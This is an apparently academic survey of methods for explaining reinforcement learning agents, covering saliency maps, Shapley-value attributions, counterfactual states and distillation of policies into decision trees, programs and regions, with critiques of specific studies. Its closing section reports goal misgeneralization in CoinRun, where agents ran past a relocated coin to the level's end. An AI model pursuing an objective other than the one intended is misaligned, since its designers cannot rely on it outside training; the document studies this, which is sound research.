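Many agents receive images, and a *saliency map* colours each part of an image according to how strongly the output depends on it. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made such maps by blurring one small region at a time. If I is the current frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and M is a mask that is strongest at the chosen point and fades out around it, the altered frame is

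I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

The blur makes the position of a ball, for example, less certain without adding new edges, as a grey square would. The network computes a score for each action before it converts the scores into probabilities. If u(I) is the list of scores, the saliency of the chosen point is

S = ½‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

The researchers calculated this at every fifth pixel, and made a second map from the changes in the value estimate.

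One test of the method used agents trained on games with "hint pixels" at the top of the screen that showed an expert's next action. Control agents saw random hint pixels. The two groups played similarly, but only the first group's maps highlighted the hints, so the method can find an input that an agent relies on. The method also helped with a weak Ms. Pac-Man agent, whose maps highlighted the corridors but not the ghosts. This led to the discovery that the agent lost no reward when a ghost caught it.

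Other interpretations of the maps are less certain. As the ball approached a Pong agent, the map highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability and had overfitted to one opponent. But this agent has a memory, and the blur affected only the current frame. The map could look the same if the agent had worked out the ball's path from earlier frames.

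### SARFA: features that matter for one action

These maps add up the changes across all actions, so they don't explain any particular action. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma et al., 2019) gives an example in which the chess program Stockfish traps a rook and a queen by moving a bishop to b6. Removing White's own queen changes the value of every move, so older methods highlight it, although it plays no part in the trap. They also highlight a black pawn whose removal would only make a different bishop move more attractive.

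Their method, SARFA, applies two criteria. *Specificity* means that removing a feature should hurt the chosen action more than the others. SARFA converts the action values into shares,

P(s,a) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ exp Q(s,b)

where the sum runs over all actions b, and measures how far the chosen action's share falls. This drop is Δp. *Relevance* means that the change should not rearrange the other actions. SARFA leaves out the chosen action, recalculates the shares of the rest, and measures how much they differ before and after the change with a standard distance between distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence D. The saliency combines both criteria:

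K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

This is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, which is low if either of them is low.

At the fork with p = 0.10, the short route has a value of 4 and the long one 3, so the short route's share is 0.73. Raising p to 0.20 lowers the short route's value to 1 and its share to 0.12, so Δp = 0.61. There is only one other action, so K is 1 and the saliency is 0.76. If an obstacle instead adds one step to both routes, the state value falls from 4 to 3 but the shares don't change, so SARFA gives the obstacle a saliency of zero.

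Puri and colleagues asked three strong players to mark the important pieces in 100 chess puzzles, and SARFA matched their choices better than the older methods did. Skilled players also solved more puzzles with its maps. However, SARFA's relevance criterion lowers the black pawn's saliency by design, even though the pawn is part of the answer to "Why not the other bishop move?" The shares also depend on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten would leave an optimal agent's behaviour unchanged but raise the saliency of p from 0.76 to almost 1.

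### Testing claims drawn from saliency maps

People usually want to know more than which pixels matter. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps. Forty of the claims tried to explain the agent's behaviour, and only three had further experimental evidence. Some were too vague to test, such as the claim that an agent had mistaken a diver for an enemy.

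The researchers then tested three such explanations on agents they had trained. They used versions of Atari games in which they could move objects directly, so the altered screens still showed valid game states. They drew the maps with three methods.

Atrey and colleagues first tested an explanation from Breakout, where players bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall, and the saliency map highlights the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the map should also highlight a tunnel elsewhere. But when they shifted the bricks sideways or mirrored the scene, the highlighting changed. It depended on where the tunnel was, so the map did not show that the agent had learned a general concept of a tunnel.

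In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. The researchers fixed the score, randomised it, repeatedly reset it to zero, or made it count down. These changes reduced the agent's rewards by different amounts, but the saliency of the score stayed nearly the same. The correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was between 0.04 and 0.27. The saliency map correctly identified the score as something the agent depends on, but it did not show how the agent uses it.

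The third explanation, which had seemed clear from watching the game, was that enemies become more salient as they approach because the agent has learned to avoid them. But measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between distance and saliency, and moving the enemies closer barely changed their saliency.

Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for finding hypotheses but cannot confirm them. Their evidence supports this, though it covers only one type of agent in two games. In the Breakout and enemy tests, they measured saliency but not whether the agent aimed at tunnels or dodged enemies, so the agents may have had these skills even though the maps were poor evidence for them.

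### Benchmarks and learned masks

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compares five methods for making saliency maps on four games. One test checks whether a map depends on the network's learned weights, because a map that looks the same for a randomised network can't explain what the agent has learned. Another removes parts of the input to check whether the highlighted parts drive the decision. Huber, Limmer and André also point out that an action value combines how good the state is with how good the action is, so a change in it could come from either.

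*Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, 2025) argues that blurring one region at a time ignores the joint effect of several regions. Its system, VisionMask, trains a second network to produce a mask for each action. The agent should still choose the action when it sees only what the mask keeps, and should have no preference among actions when it sees only the rest. A penalty keeps the masks small.

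In Super Mario Bros., VisionMask scored 95.9% on accuracy, which measures whether the mask preserves the agent's choice of action, while SARFA and the blurring method each scored 16.9%. In a driving simulator, VisionMask scored 98.1% and SARFA 97.6%. The measure favours VisionMask, which was trained on almost the same objective. A screen with most of its content removed is also unlike anything the agent saw in training, so a mask could lead the agent to the same action for reasons that don't apply in normal play.

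### Dividing the credit among features

*Shapley values* deal with joint effects by considering every combination of features. The economist Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are the features, F is the set of all of them, and v(C) is the agent's output when only the features in C are known. The credit of feature i is

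φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (|F| − |C| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

where the sum runs over every set C that does not contain i. This means revealing the features one by one, recording how much the output changes when feature i appears, and averaging over all possible orders.

Shapley proved that only this formula meets four conditions. The credits add up to the total change in output, a feature that never changes the output gets no credit, and interchangeable features get equal credit. If two games are added together, each feature's credits are also added.

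Suppose the length of the long route, d, also varies. The long route is then worth 10 − d, and the short route's advantage over it is

(7 − 30p) − (10 − d) = d − 3 − 30p

At the baseline of p = 0.2 and d = 5, the advantage is −4. In the state with p = 0.1 and d = 7, it is 1, an increase of 5. Lowering the risk adds 3 and lengthening the long route adds 2, whichever change is made first, so the credits are +3 for p and +2 for d.

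The credits differ if we explain the optimal agent's choice instead of the advantage. Changing only p gives an advantage of −1, and changing only d gives −2, so the agent takes the short route only after both changes. Each feature therefore gets half the credit for the choice. Changing one feature at a time would be misleading. From the baseline, neither change alone affects the choice, so both features would seem irrelevant. From the actual state, undoing either change reverses the choice, so each feature would seem fully responsible.

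### How to hide a feature from a policy

The example treats a feature as unknown by setting it to its baseline value, which assumes that p and d vary independently. The choice of method matters because a policy has no defined behaviour when part of its input is missing. Researchers could instead train a new agent without the feature, but it might learn a different strategy. They could also give the original agent a special symbol for "unknown", but it never learned what that symbol means.

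Most earlier applications filled the gap with values from randomly chosen states. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, call this *off-manifold*, because it can combine values that never occur together. They propose an *on-manifold* alternative that averages the agent's behaviour over the states that fit the known features:

π_C(a|s) = Σ p(s′|s_C) π(a|s′)

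Here s_C stands for the known feature values, and p(s′|s_C) is the probability that the agent is in state s′ given those values. The result is the best prediction of the agent's action, measured by squared error, that an observer can make from these features alone.

The two methods can disagree about the agent that takes the short route if and only if the floor is grey. Suppose half of its forks have p = 0.05 and a grey floor, and the other half have p = 0.20 and a white floor. The table shows the probability that the agent takes the short route at a fork with p = 0.05 and a grey floor, and the resulting credits.

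| Known features | On-manifold | Off-manifold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Risk only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Floor only | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Credit for the risk** | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Credit for the floor** | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The on-manifold method gives the risk half the credit because the risk reveals the colour of the floor, even though the agent ignores the risk. The off-manifold method gives all the credit to the floor, but it requires testing the agent on grey floors with high risk, a combination that never occurred.

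Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, mainly use the on-manifold version. They argue that an agent's reaction to an impossible state can't be interpreted, and that neural networks usually use every input to some extent anyway. They add that users have to understand which assumption the numbers are based on. But at the fork, a grey floor with high risk is possible, though unfamiliar, so the off-manifold credits are more useful to someone who wants to know what the agent would do there.

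### Behaviour, return and predicted return

A response model must also specify which output it explains. Beechey and colleagues (2023) describe a small grid in which going north is always the best action. An agent that always goes north does not need to know its position. Yet when they applied Shapley values to the action values, the vertical coordinate received a credit of −0.5 in one square. Without the coordinates, the predicted return is the average over all squares, 8.5, and learning the vertical coordinate lowers it to 8. The credit describes how the coordinate changes the prediction, but hiding the coordinate would change neither the agent's behaviour nor its return.

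One can explain the return itself by hiding features in one state and dividing the resulting change in return among the features. The agent acts in that state on the features that remain, then follows its original policy. In a taxi game, knowing the destination before picking up the passenger had a negative effect on the return. If the agent knows the destination but not where the passenger is, it is more likely to drive straight to the destination.

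A feature can also influence an agent's behaviour without affecting its return. Beechey and colleagues (2025) imagine a car that follows a road sign to the right at a junction where both directions lead to the goal equally fast. The sign gets credit for the car's turn but none for the return the car earns.

### Approximating Shapley values

The number of feature combinations doubles with every added feature. With 36 features there are about 69 billion, and each requires an average over many states. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore train two networks to estimate the Shapley values. The first takes states with randomly hidden features and learns to predict the agent's action probabilities. Since the hidden values are missing from its input, its best prediction is the on-manifold average. The second uses these predictions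 to learn the Shapley values of all features at once.

In a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, the mean squared error fell below 0.01. In larger versions, with 24 to 36 features, each network needed roughly a million training updates, and this number did not grow with the size of the game. Nobody can calculate the exact values for these larger games, so the results show that training converges but not that the credits are correct. In one position with 36 features, the credit went mostly to the guesses that narrowed down the code and none went to the empty rows, which is plausible. Beechey and Şimşek also found that they could replace the first network with the agent's action in a single randomly drawn matching state, which halved the training time in the small game.

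### Counterfactual states

An alternative to dividing credit is to look for a *counterfactual state*, one that is close to the actual state but in which the agent would have acted differently. The optimal agent takes the short route at p = 0.10 and d = 7. It would take the long one if p rose past 0.133 or d fell below 6. Which change is smaller depends on how the researcher weighs risk against steps.

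Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, developed an early method for Atari games. One network compresses the screen into a code, and training removes from this code any information about which action the agent will choose. A second network, the generator, redraws the screen from the code and a list of action probabilities. To keep the screen realistic, the method does not just enter new probabilities. It takes the agent's own internal representation of the screen, maps it to a more compact code z₀, and searches for a nearby code z that minimises

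‖z − z₀‖² + log(1 − π(z,a′))

where π(z,a′) is the probability of the alternative action a′ after z has been translated back into the agent's representation. The first term keeps the change small and the second makes the alternative more likely. The generator then draws the new screen. In one Space Invaders example, removing a single enemy changed the action from "move left and shoot" to "move right".

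*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey by Gajcin and Dusparic, notes that a counterfactual state can have features similar to the original's but be many moves away from it. According to the survey, people also want counterfactuals to change few features, look realistic, respect causal links between features, and ideally come with steps that lead to the alternative. The survey also criticizes existing methods for varying only the features of the state, since an agent may act differently because it has a different goal. For example, a taxi can take different routes from the same spot depending on whether it is collecting or delivering a passenger.

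Whether a counterfactual needs to be reachable depends on what the reader wants to know. At the fork, p stays fixed for the whole episode, so the agent can't change a risk of 0.10 to 0.14. Comparing the two risks still shows what the agent's choice depends on, but it wouldn't help someone who wants to know how to bring about a different choice.

### Comparing counterfactual methods in EARL

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) presents EARL, a software library with four methods for finding counterfactual states. GANterfactual-RL sorts recorded states by the agent's action and trains a network to translate a state from one group into another. The three RACCER methods run the environment and search for sequences of actions that lead to a suitable state. They select for states that are few actions away, likely under the agent's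 own policy, and reached reliably despite chance events. The basic version uses a tree search. RACCER-Advance searches forward from the current state with an evolutionary algorithm, and RACCER-Rewind goes back a few steps and searches for different actions from there.

The researchers tested the methods on an agent that moves bikes between five stations in a simulated bike-sharing system with 38 features. They selected 100 states in which the choice of action mattered most. Every method found a counterfactual for 99% of them.

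| Method | Training beforehand | Time per explanation | Features changed | Plausible states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | 50,000 s | Under 0.001 s | 69% | 82% |
| RACCER, tree search | None | 191 s | 31% | 100% |
| RACCER-Advance | None | 35 s | 57% | 100% |
| RACCER-Rewind | None | 71 s | 59% | 100% |

A state counted as plausible if it met three simple conditions, such as no station holding more bikes than it has room for. The RACCER methods always meet these conditions because they only visit states that the simulator produces. GANterfactual-RL generates states without checking them, and almost one in five was impossible.

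All four methods change too many features. Even the best result, 31%, means about 12 of the 38 features differ from the original state, which is a lot for a reader to compare. The test also counted any change of action as a success. An action consists of a source station, a destination and a number of bikes, so a counterfactual could succeed if the agent merely moved five bikes instead of four. Gajcin and colleagues did not test whether the explanations help users.

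## How is a neural network policy turned into a model that people can read?

A response model shows which features an agent's choice depends on, but predicting the agent's next action still requires running the network. *Distillation* produces a surrogate that is small enough to read and matches the agent's choices as closely as possible. For the cautious agent at the fork, the rule "short if p is below 0.10" is a perfect surrogate. Most agents need far more than one line, so researchers have to choose the surrogate's form and limit its size.

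### Why copying the agent's own episodes is not enough

The simplest method is *behaviour cloning*. Researchers run the agent, record each state and the action it chose, and fit the surrogate to these pairs. If the surrogate is a decision tree, a standard algorithm tries splitting the states on every feature and threshold, and keeps the split that leaves the actions on each side as uniform as possible. It then splits each side in the same way.

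A surrogate can match the agent closely on recorded states and still make many mistakes when it acts on its own. Suppose the long route at the fork follows a path and the agent always walks down the middle, so the records contain no states at the edge. If the surrogate once steps to the edge, it has no example to go by and may well make another mistake, which takes it further off the path. Say its fidelity on the recorded states is 98%, so it errs on 2% of steps in familiar states. Over 100 steps, the same fidelity gives an average of 2 wrong steps if the surrogate always recovers at once, and more than 57 if every step after the first mistake is also wrong.

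*DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation, adds the missing examples:

1. Run the agent and record its states and actions.
2. Fit the surrogate to the records.
3. Let the surrogate act, and record the states it reaches.
4. Query the agent for the action it would take in each of these states.
5. Add the new pairs to the records, fit the surrogate again, and return to step 3.

When the surrogate reaches the edge of the path, the action the agent would choose there might be to step back to the middle, and the next version of the surrogate can learn from that example.

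Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) produced about 40,000 surrogates with variants of this loop in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. In simple control tasks and with simulated robots, DAgger's surrogates earned more reward on average than cloned ones. They almost always matched the original agent in the simple tasks, but with robots and Atari games the average surrogate fell well short of it. The loop requires a simulator or another setting where a bad early surrogate can fail safely. The surrogates in the 2026 studies described below all learned from recordings of the agent's own episodes instead.

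### VIPER: weighting states by what is at stake

DAgger treats all mistakes alike. VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in 2018, gives each state a weight:

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s,a)

This weight is the state value V minus the value of the worst action. For the optimal agent at the fork, V is the larger of 7 − 30p and 3. At p = 0, the weight is 7 − 3 = 4. At p = 0.13, the short route is worth 3.1, so the weight is 3.1 − 3 = 0.1. One mistake at p = 0 counts as much as 40 mistakes at p = 0.13.

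The weights change which surrogates score well. Suppose the surrogate for this agent switches at 0.10 instead of 0.133. On the twenty test values from 0.01 to 0.20, it disagrees with the agent four times, so its fidelity is 80%. But those four states carry only 7% of the total weight, so its weighted fidelity under VIPER is 93%. This weighting is sensible if the surrogate will replace the agent, because the four mistakes do little harm. It is less helpful to someone who wants to know exactly where the agent switches.

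The weight compares the best action with the worst, but the surrogate may choose a different action when it makes a mistake. Suppose the agent could also step straight into lava at the fork, for a return of −21. The weights would become 28 at p = 0 and 24.1 at p = 0.13, so the two states would count almost equally, even if no surrogate ever confused the lava with a route. Using the worst action lets researchers calculate the weight before they have a surrogate, and the loss from a mistake can never exceed that weight.

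Kohler and colleagues got their best results in the Atari games with this weighting. But it requires action values, which agents trained with PPO, a common algorithm, don't estimate. It also requires the lowest of those values, which is hard to find when actions vary continuously.

### Trees, machines and programs

A tree that predicts only actions doesn't show how much return the agent expects. *TripleTree* (Bewley and Lawry, 2021) chooses splits that jointly help predict the action, the state value, and how the state will change in the next step. For the optimal agent at the fork, one split at 0.133 is enough to predict the action. But the value on the short-route side runs from 7 down to 3, so TripleTree might add a split at 0.067. This separates states with an average value of 6 from states with an average value of 4, although the agent takes the short route in both. The tree is larger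 than predicting actions requires, but a reader can also see the expected return and trace where the agent is heading by following the predicted changes from leaf to leaf.

Decision trees that take only the current observation as input also fail when an agent relies on memory. Suppose a sign shows the risk at the start of the episode and the fork comes several steps later. The agent's choice at the fork then depends on a sign that is no longer in view. A *finite-state machine* can represent this with three memory states: no sign seen yet, low risk, and high risk. The sign moves the machine from the first state to one of the other two, and that state determines the route.

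Koul, Greydanus and Fern (2018) extracted finite-state machines from networks with memory. They trained small extra networks to compress each memory vector and each observation into a code whose entries each take one of three values. They then listed the codes that occurred, recorded which observations led from one memory code to another, and merged equivalent states. For a Pong agent that played perfectly, 3 memory states and 10 observation codes were enough. The codes are unlabeled, so someone still has to look at the matching screens to work out what each one stands for.

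A surrogate can also be a program. Verma and colleagues (2018) specified a small programming language and searched it for a program whose actions were close to the network's. Kohler and colleagues print a program for MountainCar, a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The program computes three scores from the position x and the velocity v and takes the action with the highest score:

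push left: 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575

no push: −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.63

push right: −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

Near the bottom of the valley, where x is about −0.5, the program pushes left only if the car is rolling left faster than about 0.009, and it pushes right at almost any other velocity. It therefore mostly pushes the car the way it is already going, but readers have to do some algebra to see this. Researchers also use logical rules, which have their own measures of quality.

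### Dividing the state space into regions

An agent may behave simply in most situations and need a complicated rule in only a few. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) therefore divides the state space into regions and fits a separate linear formula, or subpolicy, in each. Each state belongs to the region whose centre is nearest.

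The method starts with one region and fits its formula to 100 recorded episodes. It then uses the agent's own *critic*, the network that estimates action values, to rate the formula's actions in states far enough from the region's centre. It clusters the states with the lowest ratings, makes the cluster centres the centres of new regions, and refits all the formulas. The researchers compared this with a version that places new centres at random. The table shows averages over 20 runs.

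| Task | Return of the agent | Return with critic | Return with random centres | Regions with critic | Regions with random centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleGoal | 15.2 | 13.5 | 13.4 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| MountainCar | 93.7 | 90.8 | 91.9 | 5.8 | 14.4 |
| LunarLander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 160.8 | 55.9 | 152.0 |
| BipedalWalker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 195.1 | 116.7 | 363.8 |

The critic cuts the number of regions by almost half in the easiest task and by about two thirds in the hardest, while reducing the return little or not at all. One run on a version of MountainCar with continuous force needed only three regions. In the middle region, which covers the bottom of the valley, the force is −1.846x + 39.945v − 1.567. A car standing still at x = −0.5 gets a force of −0.64, which pushes it left. Once it is rolling right at a speed of 0.02 at the same position, the force is +0.15, which pushes it right.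 On the right-hand slope the force is always 1, so the car accelerates towards the exit.

The surrogates for the other tasks are harder to read. LunarLander has 8 inputs and 2 outputs, so its 56 formulas contain about 1,000 numbers. BipedalWalker has 24 inputs and 4 outputs, so its 117 formulas contain about 11,700 numbers, and the surrogate still loses more than a quarter of the return.

The method's use of the critic also has a weakness, because a low rating can mean either that the formula's action is poor or that the state is bad whatever the agent does. For example, if a surrogate always goes the long way at the fork, its action is worth 3 both at p = 0.05, where the optimal agent would get 5.5, and at p = 0.20, where nothing better is available. Subtracting the rating from the state value would separate the two cases, because the difference is 2.5 in the first and zero in the second.

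### Learning a tree directly

Researchers can also train a new agent whose policy is a tree from the start. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) does this by changing the task so that the policy receives only a lower and an upper bound for each feature, not its value. Before each move, the bounds start as wide as possible. The agent can then move or run a test, such as comparing a feature p with 0.133, which narrows the bounds and incurs a small penalty. Since the choice depends only on the bounds, every series of tests that ends in a move is one branch of a decision tree. Researchers can therefore train a neural network on this task and then convert its policy into an exactly equivalent tree.

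The penalty controls the size of the tree. Suppose p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.20. Without a test, the best choice is the short route, which returns 7 − 30 × 0.10 = 4 on average. With a test of whether p is below 0.133, the agent takes the short route in two thirds of cases, with an average return of 5, and gets 3 in the rest, which averages 4.33 overall. The test raises the average return by 0.33, so the best policy is a tree with one split if the penalty per test is below 0.33, and always taking the short route if it is higher.

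VIPER has to approximate a policy that may not fit into a small tree, while this method searches for the best policy that does. But this method produces a new agent, so it can't explain an existing one.

### How much accuracy does a larger tree buy?

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, trained teams of simulated drones to find targets on a 20-by-20 grid while exchanging messages, then distilled each drone's policy into a decision tree. With five drones, the trees agreed with the networks in 91.2% of test states at depth 10, 95.4% at depth 12, 97.9% at depth 15 and 98.3% at depth 20. Going from depth 15 to depth 20 therefore added only 0.4 percentage points of agreement, while the number of internal nodes, each of which is a test, grew from about 1,800 to about 4,200. Even at 97.9% agreement, the tree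 and the network would disagree about four times in an episode of 200 steps.

The choice of features mattered more than depth. On the drones' 14 raw inputs, trees of depth 15 reached only 78.2%. The researchers then designed 50 features, such as the distance to the nearest target, the messages received and the time remaining, and these account for the rise to 97.9%. A tree needs many splits to derive a distance from raw coordinates, because each split tests only one number.

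A larger surrogate can be less faithful than a smaller one. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained an agent to switch connections in a simulated grid with 14 substations to prevent overloads. They recorded states in which at least one line carried more than 85% of its limit and fitted a decision tree with 100 leaves and a depth of 18. The tree matched the agent's top action in 78.3% of test states. A random forest, which combined the votes of 100 trees and had 190,628 nodes in total, matched it in only 63.3%. This is probably because the researchers sampled three actions per state from the agent's probabilities, so the same state could appear with different actions. The forest may have fitted these inconsistencies, while the small tree predicted the most common action.

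Agreement rises to 99.9% if any of the three top-ranked actions counts as a match, but high agreement is easier to reach because the agent relied heavily on two of its 219 actions.

The small tree also did better than the agent it imitated, keeping the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 test episodes, against 37 for the agent. Dmitruka and Freivalds point out that the agent's training had not fully converged and that it sometimes picked an inferior action at random, whereas the tree always makes the same choice in the same state. An operator may welcome the improvement, but it also means that the tree does not accurately describe the agent.

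The tree also seems to rely mainly on different inputs from the agent. When the researchers shuffled the values of one input at a time, the agent was most sensitive to the load on a particular line, and the tree to which of two conductors a piece of equipment was connected to. If low-risk paths at the fork always had a grey floor, a tree could similarly split on floor colour and match every recorded choice of an agent that looks only at p. Shuffling is an imperfect test when inputs are correlated, as they are in a power grid, but the result is a good reason not to assume that the agent bases its decisions on the tree's conditions.

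### When does a tree stop being readable?

Whether people can read a model depends on whether they want to work through the calculation for one decision or understand the whole policy, a distinction made by Kohler and colleagues. The drones' trees have a depth of 15, so a patient person can follow any one decision through at most 15 tests. But 1,800 tests are too many to keep in mind, so the tree doesn't give a person an overview of the drone's strategy.

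User studies are expensive, so the researchers proposed a stand-in for each kind of reading. For single decisions, they measured how long a computer takes to choose an action. For the whole policy, they measured the program's size in bytes. To make the comparison fair, they first "unfolded" every surrogate into plain Python that spells out each operation. Without this step, large and small surrogates of the same type got almost the same scores, because software libraries hid the computation.

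Trees did better than small neural networks on time because each decision uses only one branch. A network could do better on size than a tree with the same number of parameters. The best balance of reward and readability came from a small network in LunarLander and from a tree in Pong. None of the surrogates solved Seaquest, an Atari game whose state takes 180 numbers to describe.

The measures agree with earlier user studies, which found trees easier to understand than equations, but Kohler and colleagues did not test the measures on people. The measures also don't provide a cut-off beyond which a tree is unreadable, or account for what the features mean. Renaming "vertical speed" to "feature 13" throughout a program would make it harder to read but wouldn't change how long it takes to run.

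Pruning can make a tree smaller. The usual method adds a penalty for each leaf and removes splits that don't reduce errors enough to offset it. Two of the 2026 studies instead shorten their trees only for human readers. Farooq and Iqbal use the full trees for automated safety checks and suggest that auditors trace the paths to leaves where collisions are likely, which gives subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes. Because these paths are complete, they lead to the same actions as in the full tree. The other study, *ReShap*, prints only the top three levels of its trees but measures the performance of the full ones. Its scores therefore don't apply to the printed trees, whose three levels of splits lead to at most eight leaves and so can show at most 8 of the 18 actions in one of its games.

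### ReShap

SILVER (Li, Siddique and Cao, 2025) calculates Shapley values for many states, groups the states by these values, looks for points on the border between groups, and fits a linear formula to those points. It works only for tasks with two actions. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) extends it to more actions by finding a border point for every pair of actions and querying the agent for the right action there. Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions and therefore 36 pairs, so the interpretable surrogate had only 36 examples to learn from.

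*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) drops the border points and fits the surrogates to all the states recorded while running each agent for 1,000 episodes. It still calculates Shapley values, but only to show which features matter, so they don't affect the surrogates.

For the two Atari games, Ms. Pac-Man and RoadRunner, an image-processing network first condenses the screen into 16 numbers. The third task, LunarLander, needs no such step because its state consists of eight physical quantities, such as speed and angle. The researchers trained agents with three standard algorithms, DQN, PPO and A2C, and fitted three types of surrogate to each agent. These were a decision tree; logistic regression, which calculates a score for every action and picks the action with the highest score; and linear regression, which calculates a single number and rounds it to the number of an action. The table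 shows each surrogate's return as a percentage of the agent's.

| Task and agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | About 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | About 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | About 0% |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | About 0% |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |
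| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |

The table leaves out the A2C agents for the Atari games. Each chose the same action in every recorded state, so any surrogate could copy them perfectly.

Linear regression fails because the numbering of the actions is arbitrary. In LunarLander, action 1 fires the left engine, action 2 the main engine and action 3 the right engine. If the evidence is evenly split between left and right, the formula gives 2 and the lander fires its main engine. Such errors add up over an episode until the lander crashes. DAgger is meant to prevent this drift.

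For the DQN agent in LunarLander, logistic regression had a lower fidelity than the tree (73.0% against 78.0%) but achieved more than four times its return. The earlier version of the method produced similar mismatches. In RoadRunner, a tree with a fidelity of only 54.7% achieved a higher return than its agent. Qian and colleagues therefore treat return as the main measure and fidelity as secondary. That makes sense for choosing a replacement controller, but fidelity should come first when explaining the agent, because a surrogate that achieves twice the agent's return is clearly behaving differently.

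The human study tested only the tree for the PPO agent in Ms. Pac-Man. In each of four questions, the 50 participants had to work out the tree's action from the values of three features. The researchers recorded their answers and how long they took, then had them rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. The paper concludes that its surrogates preserve human comprehensibility and trust.

The study provides weak support for this. Its questions concern features 2, 4 and 12, with values in the thousands, but the ReShap tree splits on features 13, 7 and 11 at thresholds such as 0.81. The questions seem to test the older tree from the 2025 version, which was fitted to 36 points and had its own study with 30 participants. In that tree, one path leads to action 7 if feature 12 is at most 14,173, feature 4 at most 2,305 and feature 2 at most 6,695. The second question gives these features values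 of 6,893, 765 and 6,188, in that order, so the answer is action 7. Even with the right tree, the task would only have shown that people can compare numbers with thresholds, not that they understand how the agent plays Ms. Pac-Man.

### Can a tree over sixteen unnamed features explain anything?

In ReShap's main example, from Ms. Pac-Man, the tree predicts action 7 because feature 13 is 6.81, above its threshold of 0.81, while feature 7 is 0, below 1.97, and feature 11 is 11.71, below 20.08. The prediction is reliable, since the agent chose this action in about 99.7% of the 76,141 recorded states that follow the same path. But the path doesn't show whether the agent was fleeing a ghost or collecting pellets. The researchers had a language model describe the path, and it could only repeat that one feature was above its threshold and the others were below theirs.

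The tree explains only how the agent gets from 16 numbers to an action. The network that turns the screen into those numbers is as opaque as before, and most of what people want to understand happens there. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that these features lack meaning and hope to find more meaningful ones using models that process both images and text. Researchers could also label the existing features with the methods used on CoinRun, by checking which objects activate each feature and what happens when that feature is removed.

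A decision tree is easier to understand when its input variables have meaningful names. In LunarLander, for example, one path in the tree for the PPO agent leads to firing the main engine if the vertical speed is at most −0.1 and the angular speed is at most 0.02. Someone who has never seen the network can understand that the agent brakes when it is falling too fast, and can judge whether this is sensible.

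Names can also come from outside the agent. Kohler and colleagues built their Atari surrogates using versions of the games that list the positions of objects instead of pixels. A tree over these positions could contain a rule like "move up if the ball is above the paddle". But if the agent sees only pixels, it may not represent the ball's height, and the rule would then correctly describe what the agent does but not how it decides.

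## How can one find out what objective an agent is pursuing?

A surrogate of an agent's policy describes what the agent does in states like those researchers recorded, while a model of its objective can also predict what it will do in unfamiliar states. Researchers can't determine the objective from the reward function alone, because an agent may earn the same reward in training by pursuing any of several objectives, and it may have learned any of them.

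### CoinRun with the coin moved

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun levels in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Only the coin earned a reward. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. In training, heading for the coin and heading right had earned the same reward, so the reward did not favor learning one over the other.

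Counting collected coins doesn't show which objective an agent has, because a coin is often in the agent's path anyway. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similarly trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible and could only be hit by accident. Their agents missed the visible coin less often than that, so they may not have ignored it completely.

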